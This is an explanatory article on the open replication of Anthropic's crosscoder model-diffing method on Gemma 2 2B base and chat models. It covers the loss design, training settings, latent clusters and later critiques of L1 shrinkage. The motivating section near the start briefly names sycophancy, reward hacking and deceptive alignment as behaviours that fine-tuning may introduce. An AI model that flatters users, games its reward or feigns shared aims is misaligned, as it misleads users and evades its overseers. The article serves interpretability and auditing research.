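# The Open-Source Replication of Anthropic's Sparse Crosscoders for Comparing Base and Fine-Tuned Models

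## What model diffing asks, and how a crosscoder answers it

In October 2024, Connor Kissane, Robert Krzyzanowski, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda published a post on LessWrong, an online forum that carries much AI safety research. They repeated an experiment that the AI company Anthropic had run on its own closed model, Claude, using Google's open Gemma 2 2B models instead. The experiment is an example of model diffing, which means finding and interpreting internal differences between two models, usually one model before and after fine-tuning. Both teams used a crosscoder, a neural network that learns a single dictionary of concepts for two models and measures separately how much each concept matters in each model.

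Developers make a conversational language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. This gives the base model. Developers then fine-tune the same weights on far less data until the model follows instructions and holds a conversation, which gives the chat model. Google distributes Gemma 2 2B in both forms and labels the chat version "IT", for instruction-tuned. A base model may continue a question with more questions, whereas the chat model answers it or declines to. Model diffing is the study of what changed inside the network to produce the chat model's behaviour.

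### Why study the difference

Interpretability researchers have mostly tried to reverse-engineer an entire model, or the part of one that performs a particular task. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) argue that the difference between two models may be an easier target. Pretraining establishes general knowledge and generic circuitry, and fine-tuning typically uses a small fraction of the compute, so the changes from fine-tuning should be limited in scope. Many studies suggest that fine-tuning mostly shifts and repurposes abilities the base model already has, but Minder and colleagues consider the question open.

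*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), the Anthropic research note that introduced the crosscoder, traces the idea of model diffing to OpenAI's Clarity Team in 2018. Chris Olah, who was on that team and later co-wrote the note, presented the idea as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland in 2019. The strategy resembles software review, where a programmer checks only the lines that changed since the last approved version. An auditor who had already examined one deployed model could similarly check only what changed in its successor.

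A diff of two source files shows exactly what changed in a form a person can read, but a list of the numerical changes to a network's weights is unreadable. Older methods for comparing networks, such as SVCCA from 2017, avoid this problem by computing an aggregate score of how similar two representations are, but an auditor can't tell from that score which concept is new. Model diffing therefore needs units that a person can inspect one at a time.

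Safety researchers care about fine-tuning because several of the behaviours they worry about seem to arise during it. The post *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* names sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task) and deceptive alignment (appearing to share the trainers' aims while pursuing others). It opens by asking whether model diffing could have stopped OpenAI from releasing an absurdly sycophantic update. Lindsey and colleagues add that many theoretical arguments about risk are specifically about fine-tuned models, especially those trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the outcomes it reaches.

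A footnote to *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* notes, however, that base models can probably behave in these ways too, and that fine-tuning may mainly change how often they do so and what triggers it. If so, a search for new concepts alone would miss changes that matter, such as an old concept becoming active in new situations.

### From an activation to a dictionary

These models are transformers, which carry a vector for each token from layer to layer. Each layer adds its output to this vector, called the residual stream. The vector's value at one layer is the activation that a crosscoder takes as input, and in Gemma 2 2B it has 2,304 coordinates.

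Single coordinates rarely match single concepts. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular. The overlap causes little interference as long as few features are active at once.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo this packing. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent (Anthropic's term is "feature"), and researchers interpret a latent by looking at the text on which it is active. Training an SAE on one model means minimising the average, over many tokens, of

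$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

where $x$ is the activation, $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt version, $f_i(x)\geq 0$ is the activation strength of latent $i$, $d_i$ is that latent's decoder vector (the direction it contributes) and $\|\cdot\|$ is the length of a vector. The first term charges for inaccuracy. The second, the L1 penalty, charges for total latent activation, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ to close a loophole: otherwise training could make every $f_i$ tiny and every $d_i$ long, and the sum would rebuild the activation just as well at almost no charge.

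If one SAE is trained on the base model and another on the chat model, the two dictionaries are hard to compare because their entries have to be matched. Two training runs give somewhat different dictionaries even on the same data, so an entry with no match in the other dictionary might reflect fine-tuning or chance. Lindsey and colleagues raise this problem for dictionaries from different layers of one model, and it applies equally to two models. A crosscoder avoids it by matching the entries as part of training.

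### The two-model crosscoder, step by step

Lindsey and colleagues first designed the crosscoder to follow features across the layers of a single model. The version for model diffing uses two models in place of several layers.

The same text goes through both models, so each token has two activations at the chosen layer, $h^{\text{base}}(x)$ and $h^{\text{chat}}(x)$, where $x$ now stands for the text up to and including that token. Each activation is a vector of $d$ numbers.

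Two encoders, one for each model, feed a single latent activation:

$$f_i(x)=\text{ReLU}\left(e_i^{\text{base}}\cdot h^{\text{base}}(x)+e_i^{\text{chat}}\cdot h^{\text{chat}}(x)+b_i\right)$$

Here $e_i^{\text{base}}$ and $e_i^{\text{chat}}$ are the encoder vectors of latent $i$, the dots are inner products, $b_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. Because the addition happens before the ReLU, a strong signal in either model can switch the latent on. The latent has one strength per token, shared by both models, so there is no separate value for its activity in the base model.

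Two decoders then turn the same list of strengths back into two activations:

$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}}(x)=\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i^{\text{base}}+c^{\text{base}},\qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}}(x)=\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i^{\text{chat}}+c^{\text{chat}}$$

The hats mark reconstructed activations, $d_i^{\text{base}}$ and $d_i^{\text{chat}}$ are latent $i$'s decoder vectors for the two models, and $c^{\text{base}}$ and $c^{\text{chat}}$ are constant vectors also learned during training. Since both models share the same strengths, any difference between the models has to appear in the length or direction of the decoder vectors.

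Training adjusts the encoders, decoders and offsets, and leaves the two language models untouched. For each token the loss is

$$\|h^{\text{base}}-\hat{h}^{\text{base}}\|^2+\|h^{\text{chat}}-\hat{h}^{\text{chat}}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\left(\|d_i^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

The first two terms are the errors in reconstructing each model's activation, and the last is the L1 penalty. Minder and colleagues point out that, except for the penalty, this is identical to training an ordinary SAE on the two activations joined into one vector of $2d$ numbers.

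### Why the penalty adds two lengths

For a joined vector, the natural sparsity penalty would use the norm of the joined decoder, $\sqrt{\|d_i^{\text{base}}\|^2+\|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|^2}$. Lindsey and colleagues instead added the norms of the two decoders. This choice determines whether a crosscoder finds latents that belong to one model.

Suppose a latent's chat decoder has norm 1, and a base decoder of norm 0.1 would make the base model's rebuilt activation slightly more accurate. Adding that base decoder raises the penalty from 1 to about 1.005 under the joined formula and from 1 to 1.1 under the sum, an increase twenty times as large. With the joined formula, a little base norm adds almost nothing to the penalty, so training tends to keep it. With the sum, the penalty grows in proportion to the base norm even when that norm is small, so training pushes the base decoder to zero unless it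 reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a follow-up from Anthropic by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that separate norms encourage latents exclusive to one model and that a joint norm does not produce them.

The second reason for using the sum is that it lets researchers compare a crosscoder's loss directly with the combined loss of separate SAEs. A latent with norm 1 in both models has a penalty of 2 under the sum but only 1.41 under the joined formula. The joined formula in effect reduces the penalty for spreading a latent over both models, which would skew the comparison. Lindsey and colleagues concede that the joined version achieves a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active latents, and suggest using it when neither latents exclusive to one model nor the loss comparison matters.

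The pressure towards zero can also erase the base decoder of a concept that the base model does contain. Minder and colleagues later studied this fault in detail.

### Sorting latents by decoder norm

After training, each latent has a decoder norm in each model, and a single ratio compares them:

$$r_i=\frac{\|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|}{\|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|+\|d_i^{\text{base}}\|}$$

A latent with chat norm 0.9 and base norm 0.1 has a relative decoder norm of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9, so it mainly helps reconstruct the chat model's activation. Equal norms give 0.5, whatever their size. The value is 1 when the base decoder norm is zero and 0 when the chat decoder norm is zero, so latents near 1 are chat-only, latents near 0 are base-only, and latents near 0.5 are shared.

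The boundaries are conventions. The Gemma replication's released code, *crosscoder model diff replication*, classifies a latent as shared when the ratio is between 0.3 and 0.7. Minder and colleagues use a different formula, $\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{\|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|-\|d_i^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|,\,\|d_i^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$, which also runs from 0 to 1 and gives 0.5 for equal norms, but puts the other values in between closer to 0 or 1. For example, the latent with norms 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.94 instead of 0.9. Their cut-off of 0.9 for chat-only latents corresponds to a simple ratio of about 0.83, so comparing counts from two studies requires checking which formula each one used.

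If one model's activations are longer overall, its decoder vectors will tend to be longer too, which shifts the whole distribution towards that model. To counter this, the code in *crosscoder model diff replication* rescales each model's activations separately so that both sets have an average length of $\sqrt{d}$.

The ratio doesn't measure direction, so a latent can have a ratio of 0.5 even when its two decoder vectors point in quite different directions. For shared latents, researchers therefore also compute the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and negative when they point in opposing directions.

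### What Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle-layer residual streams of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. When they plotted the relative decoder norms, the latents fell into three obvious clusters: base-only, shared and chat-only. Each model had 4,000 to 5,000 exclusive latents. Together these make up at most one per cent of the dictionary, which fits the hope that fine-tuning leaves most of a model's concepts in place.

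Almost all the shared latents had closely aligned decoder vectors, which Lindsey and colleagues took to mean that they represent the same concept and do the same job in both models. For a few thousand, the similarity was very low or even negative. They guessed that the chat model uses an existing concept in a new way, but did not pursue the idea. These exceptions are about as numerous as the latents exclusive to either model, so comparing norms alone could miss much of what changed.

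Some exclusive latents were easy to interpret. For example, some base-only latents were for human-assistant exchanges at odds with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. Lindsey and colleagues said they had cherry-picked their examples and warned that most of the exclusive latents were "not immediately interpretable", though they often found clear ones by searching among the latents active on a particular token of interest. They described their results as mixed and asked readers to treat the note like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

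Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later offered a partial explanation. In smaller models resembling Claude 3 Sonnet, exclusive latents were active roughly ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts. A shared latent is penalized for two decoders but also reduces the error in two models, so whenever a latent is worth having, a shared one yields about twice the net gain of an exclusive one. When the dictionary is too small to represent everything in the activations, an exclusive latent is worth including only if it responds to many contexts, which makes it hard to interpret. Experiments on synthetic data supported this account. With 4,096 latents for 450 true features, exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often; with 1,024 latents for 700 features, the exclusive ones became more active.

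The three clean clusters, with mostly unreadable contents in the two at the ends, needed to be re-examined, but outside researchers had no way to do this. Training a crosscoder requires both models' activations on every token of a large body of text. Anthropic lets users send text to Claude and receive text back, but does not give them access to the residual stream, and it does not offer the base model at all. Google publishes the weights of both Gemma 2 2B models, so anyone with a suitable graphics processor can extract both sets of activations and train a crosscoder on them.

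## Training the open crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B, and what it found

Anthropic published its note on 25 October 2024, and the open version followed before the end of the month. In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (2024), Kissane and colleagues describe a crosscoder with 16,384 latents, trained on the middle-layer residual streams of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Nanda suggested the project and supplied his code for a crosscoder across the layers of one model, GPT-2 Small. Kissane adapted the code to two models, trained the crosscoder, ran all the experiments and wrote the post. Conmy and Nanda advised on training and evaluation, including the choice of data, and gave feedback on the post, as did Krzyzanowski.

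### Preparing the text and the activations

The crosscoder was trained on 400 million tokens of text. Half came from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, code and other documents, with the copyrighted parts removed. The other half came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains one million conversations between people and various chatbots. Kissane and colleagues don't explain the even split, but a crosscoder can learn a latent only from text that activates it, and ordinary documents contain few conversations with an assistant. One weakness of the chat data, as Minder and colleagues point out, is that other models wrote the replies, so they are not typical of what Gemma would write.

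The official template for Gemma's chat model marks the start and end of each speaker's turn with special tokens, but it often broke the base model. Kissane and colleagues therefore put the plain label "User" before each instruction and "Assistant" before each reply. They could have kept the official template for the chat model alone, but the two models would then have received different tokens. Nanda's notes in *Crosscoders*, the earlier code published under the account neelnanda-io, also recommend giving both models the same control tokens unless this breaks the base model. Kissane and colleagues were unsure that their choice was principled, because they suspected that some chat-specific features are active mostly on the special tokens. Minder and colleagues later found many latents of this kind.

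Each sequence was 1,024 tokens long and started with a beginning-of-sequence marker. The code ran every sequence through both models and collected the activations at the input to layer 14. Gemma's layers are numbered from zero, so 14 of its 26 layers have run before this point. Minder and colleagues studied the same position but call it layer 13, because the input to layer 14 is also the output of layer 13.

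The code then discarded the activation of the opening marker, because such activations tend to be far longer vectors than the rest. Kissane and colleagues feared they would destabilise training or use up latents. The code shuffled the remaining activations in a buffer so that each training batch mixed tokens from many documents.

### Settings

Training on 400 million tokens in batches of 4,096 activations takes about 97,700 steps. The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the crosscoder's weights, was $5\times10^{-5}$, and the L1 coefficient $\lambda$ was 2. The team followed a recipe Anthropic published for SAEs in April 2024. The released code raises $\lambda$ gradually from zero over the first 5 per cent of the steps and lowers the learning rate to zero over the last 20 per cent.

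In his notes in *Crosscoders*, Nanda expected alternatives to the L1 penalty to give better results. One was TopK, which keeps only the strongest latents and doesn't penalise the size of their activations. But he thought an alternative might lose the push towards specialised latents that comes from summing the decoder norms. He judged it "probably fine" to keep the original penalty, which also kept the replication close to Anthropic's method.

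The last setting is the initial length of each decoder vector. Nanda had found his cross-layer crosscoder very sensitive to it. A length of 0.1 for each layer's vector "went terribly", and he suspected that 0.1 was the right length for all the layers' vectors joined. The Gemma run used 0.08 for each model's vector, which gives a joined length of $0.08\times\sqrt{2}\approx0.11$, close to his suggestion. Minder and colleagues also report that the initial length was crucial for their crosscoders to converge, and they used 0.05 for the version with an L1 penalty.

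Kissane and colleagues chose the batch size, learning rate, L1 coefficient, dictionary size and layer based on their experience with SAEs, without tuning them systematically. They say the starting length in particular is worth tuning more carefully. Their results also come from a single training run, so we can't tell from them how much the counts would vary with a different random start.

### How well it reconstructs the two models

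The evaluation used standard SAE measures, on samples from the same mixture of text as the training data.

| Measure | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| L0 (shared by both models) | 81 | 81 |
| Explained variance | 77.90% | 77.56% |
| Increase in cross-entropy loss | 0.488 | 0.453 |
| Cross-entropy loss recovered | 95.43% | 95.67% |

L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. A value of 81 means about 0.5 per cent of the dictionary is active on an average token. Explained variance compares the crosscoder's squared error with the error from always predicting the average activation. A perfect reconstruction would score 100 per cent, so this crosscoder misses about 22 per cent of the variation in each model. Both figures come from a single batch of 4,096 activations.

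The L1 crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained on the same two models explained about 84 per cent of the variance. It had 4.5 times as many latents, kept more of them active on each token and was trained on a different mix of text, so the gap does not mean the earlier training went wrong.

The two loss measures test whether the reconstruction preserves what the language model needs for its predictions. The evaluator replaces the real activation with the crosscoder's version, lets the remaining layers run, and records how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. Kissane and colleagues did this on 40 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The percentage of loss recovered is

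$$1-\frac{L_{\text{spliced}}-L_{\text{clean}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the untouched model's loss, $L_{\text{spliced}}$ is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss under zero ablation, which means replacing the activation with a vector of zeros.

The raw increase in loss is large despite the score of 95 per cent. Adding 0.488 to the base model's loss multiplies its perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, by $e^{0.488}\approx1.63$. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so 10 such tokens would become about 16. For the chat model the factor is about 1.57.

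The percentage is high because it is measured against zero ablation, which badly damages the model. The reported figures imply that ablation raises the base model's loss by 0.488 / (1 − 0.9543), or about 10.7, which multiplies perplexity by more than 40,000. Even a crosscoder that tripled the model's perplexity would therefore score about 90 per cent.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had described this problem a few months earlier in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Their largest SAE for OpenAI's GPT-4 recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss by this measure, but with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The later paper *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces the zeros in the baseline with the batch's average activation, on the grounds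 that a zero vector pushes the network outside its normal range and exaggerates the damage.

The raw increase needs no baseline and is the main measure in *Gemma Scope* (2024), which presents a large set of open SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. *Gemma Scope* also suggests why the residual stream is hard to reconstruct well. Later layers receive all of the earlier layers' output through this one vector, so a small error in it can do more harm than a large error in the output of a single layer's component.

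Kissane and colleagues had no other public crosscoder to compare theirs with. They considered it good enough for interpretability research, with substantial room for improvement. That seems fair for finding examples of shared or exclusive latents. The crosscoder gives weaker support for claiming that its dictionary contains everything fine-tuning changed, because the part of the activations it doesn't reconstruct clearly matters to both models' predictions.

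### The released files

| File | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Crosscoder weights | Run the crosscoder on new text, or test it with new methods, without training anything |
| Demonstration notebook | Load the weights and generate a page of strongly activating examples for a chosen latent |
| Training code | Train a crosscoder on another pair of models, after some editing |
| Tokenised training text | Reuse the same mixture of documents and conversations |
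| Training log | Compare the progress of a new run with the original |

The code is in six short Python files. `train.py` contains the settings and starts the run, `buffer.py` collects and shuffles activations, `crosscoder.py` defines the network and its loss, `trainer.py` runs the training steps, `analysis.py` draws the main plots, and `utils.py` holds helper functions. Kissane warns that the code will not run without changes, partly because it contains fixed folder paths. Anyone using the released weights must rescale each model's activations as the training code did, or the reconstructions will be wrong.

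As published, `buffer.py` would train the crosscoder on only the first 512 sequences, about 524,000 of the 400 million tokens, because of one line that needs checking before reuse. When the buffer is half used, the code is meant to refill it from the next sequences in the data. The line moves the start of the range forward but caps the end at the number of sequences in one refill, so after the first fill the range is empty and the code only reshuffles the activations it already has. Kissane and colleagues do not mention this, and they may have trained the released crosscoder with a different version of the file.

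### The same three clusters

Kissane and colleagues reproduced Anthropic's main result. When they plotted each latent's relative decoder norm, most of the 16,384 latents fell into a large shared group and two small exclusive ones, with about 225 chat-only and 60 base-only latents. They do not state the cut-offs behind these two counts, and `analysis.py` sets a cut-off only for shared latents. Minder and colleagues later reclassified the same latents with their own cut-offs and found 265 chat-only, 98 base-only and 14,652 shared. The other 1,369, about 8 per cent of the dictionary, lay between the groups, partly because Minder and colleagues used a much narrower range for shared latents (equivalent to 0.44 to 0.56 on the simple ratio) than the released code does.

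Base-only latents make up about 0.4 per cent of the dictionary, close to the 0.4 to 0.5 per cent that Anthropic found for each model. Chat-only latents make up about 1.4 per cent, roughly three times Anthropic's share. Exclusive latents are a small minority in both dictionaries, but these percentages don't measure how much fine-tuning changed each model, because Anthropic's dictionary was about 60 times larger and the models and training text were different.

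The shared latents also behaved as Anthropic had reported. The vast majority had closely aligned decoder vectors in the two models, and a few had a cosine similarity near or below zero. The alignment is good evidence that the models share these directions, because the released code starts each latent's two decoder vectors in independent random directions, so they become aligned only through training.

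The same starting point makes some of the exceptions ambiguous. A latent that never becomes active receives no training signal, so its two decoder vectors stay as they began, equal in length and almost perpendicular. It counts as shared by decoder norm but has a cosine similarity close to zero, so it could be mistaken for a concept that the two models represent differently. Kissane and colleagues do not report how many latents never became active. Clearly negative similarities can't arise this way, because the cosine similarity of two random directions in 2,304 dimensions is nearly always within a few hundredths of zero.

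### Three example latents

To interpret individual latents, Kissane and colleagues collected the passages that activated each one most strongly in a sample of one million tokens. They looked at only a handful of latents and say they cherry-picked the most interesting ones. They present one from each group.

Latent 2325 is chat-only. It seems to activate at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant begins its reply. The team had expected to find latents like this one, which respond mainly to the chat half of the data.

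The base-only latents were often hard to understand at a glance. One of them, latent 12698, seems to be active when the assistant starts to respond to an instruction. Kissane and colleagues compare it with a base-only latent in Claude that responded to dialogues with a smartphone assistant, and speculate that fine-tuning may have to "delete" and replace outdated representations of how users and assistants talk.

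Latent 15, a shared latent, seems to be active at the end of an acronym in parentheses, and in both models it makes a closing parenthesis more likely as the next token. The team found shared latents easier to interpret but less abstract than exclusive ones, much like the latents of an ordinary SAE.

The evidence for these descriptions is thin. Gao and colleagues warn that the passages that activate a latent can suggest too broad an explanation. In one of their examples, a feature was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the explanation that it responds to every "stop" still scored highly. A proper test of latent 2325 would also check instructions that do not activate it. Latent 15's effect on the next token gives some independent support for its description, but Kissane and colleagues report nothing similar for the two exclusive latents.

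Latents 2325 and 12698 also respond to almost the same place in a conversation, the boundary between an instruction and its reply. They might be an old representation and its replacement, or a single concept that the two models activate at slightly different tokens. One latent can't capture that difference because both models share its activation strength.

### Why are there more chat-only latents?

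Anthropic had found nearly equal numbers of latents exclusive to each of its two models, whereas the Gemma crosscoder has almost four chat-only latents for every base-only one. If the imbalance is real, it would suggest that fine-tuning adds more concepts than it removes. Kissane and colleagues did not know the cause, but suggested that it could be peculiar to Gemma 2 2B or an artefact of their training setup. They also did not know what data Anthropic had used or whether it had made further adjustments to training.

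A reader's comment under the post offers a different explanation for base-only latents. Fine-tuning might make a concept active all the time in the chat model. The crosscoder could then include it in the constant vector $c^{\text{chat}}$, which has no L1 penalty, and would need a latent for it only in the base model. Fine-tuning would then appear to have deleted a concept that is always active in the chat model. This is plausible for something like "an assistant is speaking", but it would enlarge the base-only group, so it cannot explain why that group is the smaller one.

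In 2025, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic investigated this question and consistently found nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents on the two sides in their own models. They could not reproduce this symmetry with synthetic activations that had unequal numbers of exclusive features, because the crosscoder's counts followed the true proportions. From this and the imbalance in Gemma, they concluded that the symmetry probably came from particulars of Anthropic's models or training setup and was not inherent to crosscoders.

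They tested one possible cause, that too many chat transcripts in the training data had produced chatbot-like latents on both sides. Training without the transcripts reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20 per cent but did not make the two sides more unequal.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also hypothesize that many exclusive latents represent concepts that both models share but that are active in partly different contexts. For example, both models might represent an assistant refusing a request, but in the fine-tuned model that representation might also depend on what the user asked. Such a concept would appear twice, once in each exclusive group, which would make the groups equal in size. In synthetic data where features were rarely active in both models at once, the crosscoder did produce equal numbers of exclusive latents for each model. They consider this a plausible explanation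 of at least part of the symmetry.

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on the same pair of Gemma models, one with the L1 penalty and the other with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latent activations across a batch. These crosscoders help narrow down the cause of the imbalance.

| Crosscoder | Latents | Chat-only | Base-only | Chat-only per base-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 million | 4,000–5,000 | 4,000–5,000 | about 1 |
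| Kissane and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | about 225 | about 60 | 3.8 |
| Same weights, recounted by Minder and colleagues | 16,384 | 265 | 98 | 2.7 |
| Minder and colleagues, L1 | 73,728 | 3,176 | 1,437 | 2.2 |
| Minder and colleagues, BatchTopK | 73,728 | 134 | 5 | 27 |

All the Gemma crosscoders skew towards chat-only latents, despite differences in code, dictionary size, web text and chat format, so Kissane's particular settings are less likely to be the cause. Minder and colleagues note that the chat model's activations have larger norms, which shifts the distribution in their own crosscoder towards chat-only. This can't fully explain the skew in the first Gemma crosscoder, because Kissane's code rescaled the activations.

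The Gemma crosscoders were all trained on the same models, and LMSYS conversations made up half of the training text each time. Anthropic's test without transcripts suggests that chat data matters little to the balance, but that test used models whose counts were already equal. Training a Gemma crosscoder on web text alone would show whether the imbalance comes from the models or from the conversations.

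## Testing whether a chat-only latent is really specific to the chat model

A chat-only latent has a base decoder vector of almost no length. Lindsey and colleagues expected such latents to mark concepts that a model learned during fine-tuning. If the base model lacks a concept, the base decoder vector is useless and training shrinks it to zero. But in April 2025 Minder and colleagues objected that the L1 penalty can also shrink it to zero when the base model has the concept, so a near-zero vector doesn't prove that the concept is new. Nanda, who had suggested the Gemma replication, supervised this work. Minder and colleagues presented it at the conference NeurIPS later that year.

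They already had a practical reason to doubt that the chat-only latents were specific to the chat model, because relatively few of those in their own L1 crosscoder were interpretable, much as Anthropic had found in Claude.

### Two faults of the L1 penalty

Minder and colleagues call the first fault Complete Shrinkage. Hold a latent's activation at 1, and suppose its concept adds a vector of length $s$ to one model's activation. If the decoder vector points the right way and has length $n$, that model's part of the loss is

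$$(s-n)^2+\lambda n$$

which is lowest at $n=s-\lambda/2$, or at $n=0$ if that would be negative. With $\lambda=0.5$, every decoder vector therefore comes out 0.25 too short. A concept with strength 1.0 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model gets decoder norms of 0.75 and 0. Its relative decoder norm is exactly 1, as if the base model had no trace of it. The base model's 0.2 ends up in the reconstruction error.

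Researchers had seen the same effect in ordinary SAEs. Wright and Sharkey's *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (2024) shows mathematically that the L1 penalty lowers a feature's activation by a constant amount and removes any feature weaker than that amount. In a crosscoder, this can remove a concept for one model but not the other, making the models appear to differ where they don't.

In the Gemma replication, $\lambda$ was 2 and the rescaled activations had an average length of 48. By the same arithmetic, the penalty would erase any base contribution shorter than 1, about 2 per cent of the average activation length.

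The second fault, Latent Decoupling, can affect even a concept that is equally strong in both models. Suppose each model represents it with strength 1. A single shared latent with decoder norms 1 and 1 adds $\lambda(1+1)=2\lambda$ to the L1 loss. The crosscoder could instead learn a chat-only latent and a base-only twin, each with norm 1 in its own model and 0 in the other. Together they give the same reconstruction and add the same amount to the loss, $\lambda(0+1)+\lambda(1+0)=2\lambda$, even though they use two active latents instead of one. Anyone sorting latents by decoder norm would then wrongly count one concept as gained and one as lost.

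Twins are more efficient when the two models use a concept in partly different contexts. A clear description would need three latents, one for contexts where the concept is active in both models and one for each model's exclusive contexts. Twins cover all three cases with two latents and the same L1 penalty, which leaves a dictionary entry free for something else. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for the equal numbers of exclusive latents in Anthropic's models.

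Minder and colleagues searched their L1 crosscoder for twins, meaning pairs of one chat-only and one base-only latent whose decoder vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.9. They found 109. In about 60 per cent of the pairs, the two latents were mainly active in different contexts, which suggests a real difference, since both models have the same direction but use it on different text. The pairs that overlap more are evidence of decoupling. Even if all 109 pairs were cases of decoupling, they would account for only about 3 per cent of the chat-only latents, but this search misses cases where several base latents together reconstruct the concept.

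### Latent Scaling, step by step

To detect both faults, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling. It ignores the latent's base decoder and measures how well the chat decoder explains the base model's activations. The first step is to find the multiplier $\beta$ that gives the best fit over many tokens $x_i$:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\underset{\beta}{\text{argmin}}\sum_i\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\|^2$$

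This is an ordinary least-squares problem with one unknown, so no further training is necessary. The solution is

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\;d_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot h^{\text{base}}(x_i)}{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2\sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

The second step repeats the fit on the chat model's activations and takes the ratio $\nu_j=\beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. A value near 0 means the latent explains almost nothing in the base model, and a value near 1 means it is equally present in both models. Even a chat-specific latent may have a ratio slightly above 0, because directions in superposition overlap.

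In a simplified case where the latent is either on or off, $\beta$ equals the strength of the concept multiplied by how often it is present when the latent is on. A ratio of 0.3 could therefore mean that, on tokens where the latent is on, the base model always has the concept at 30 per cent of its chat strength, or that it has it at full strength on 30 per cent of them.

The third step distinguishes Complete Shrinkage from Latent Decoupling. Each base activation is the sum of the crosscoder's reconstruction and its error, so the same fit can use either part as its target. For the error ratio, $\nu^{\varepsilon}$, the target is what remains of the activation after subtracting the contributions of all latents except the one being tested. A high value indicates Complete Shrinkage, because the concept is in the base activation but no base decoder accounts for it. For the reconstruction ratio,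 $\nu^{r}$, the target is the reconstruction. A high value indicates Latent Decoupling, because other latents already account for the concept in the base activation.

Applied to the examples above, with no interference from other concepts, the two ratios are:

| Latent | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Genuinely chat-specific | 0 | 0 |
| Complete Shrinkage (strengths 1.0 and 0.2) | 0.2 | 0 |
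| Latent Decoupling (the chat-only twin) | 0 | 1 |
| Properly shared | 1 | 1 |

In the shrinkage example, the error ratio recovers the true proportion between the models, 0.2 to 1.0, which the decoder norms had hidden.

Minder and colleagues count a chat-only latent as genuinely chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The shrinkage example narrowly fails this test. These cut-offs are conventions, so they also compare crosscoders over a range of thresholds. To check the method, they measured how much each scaled latent reduced the squared error in the two models. The ratio of those reductions closely followed the $\nu$ values.

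*Using Crosscoders for Diffing Base and Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2024), from MATS, the research training programme where the project began, describes an early version of the test. It trained a multiplier for each latent on the base activations and used its negative logarithm as a "base uselessness" score. Latents scoring above 4 seemed very interpretable.

A low ratio is still only limited evidence that a latent is specific to the chat model, because the fit uses only the chat decoder's direction and only tokens on which the latent is active. The base model could represent the same concept in another direction, or use it in other contexts, and the latent would still pass the test.

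### Retesting the released Gemma crosscoder

Minder and colleagues applied the test to an independently trained crosscoder, whose weights Kissane and colleagues had released. By Minder and colleagues' cut-offs, it has 265 chat-only and 98 base-only latents, more than the roughly 225 and 60 reported in the replication post. Kissane and colleagues don't state their cut-offs in the post, but if they counted latents in exactly the same weights, they must have used narrower ranges for both kinds of latent.

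The retest found signs of both Latent Decoupling and Complete Shrinkage. Of the chat-only latents, 17.7 per cent (about 47) fell inside the central 95 per cent of the range for shared latents, which suggests Latent Decoupling. Only 1.1 per cent (about three) fell inside the central half. The error ratios were even higher than in the team's own L1 crosscoder, and Minder and colleagues conclude that "quite a lot" of the chat-only latents suffer from Complete Shrinkage, though they don't give a number. Some chat-only latents remained clearly distinct from the shared ones.

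The 265 chat-only latents are therefore candidates for being specific to the chat model, and some are good candidates. The paper doesn't list results for individual latents in the released crosscoder, so latent 2325, the replication's example of a chat-only latent, still needs to be tested individually. Anyone can run this test on the public weights.

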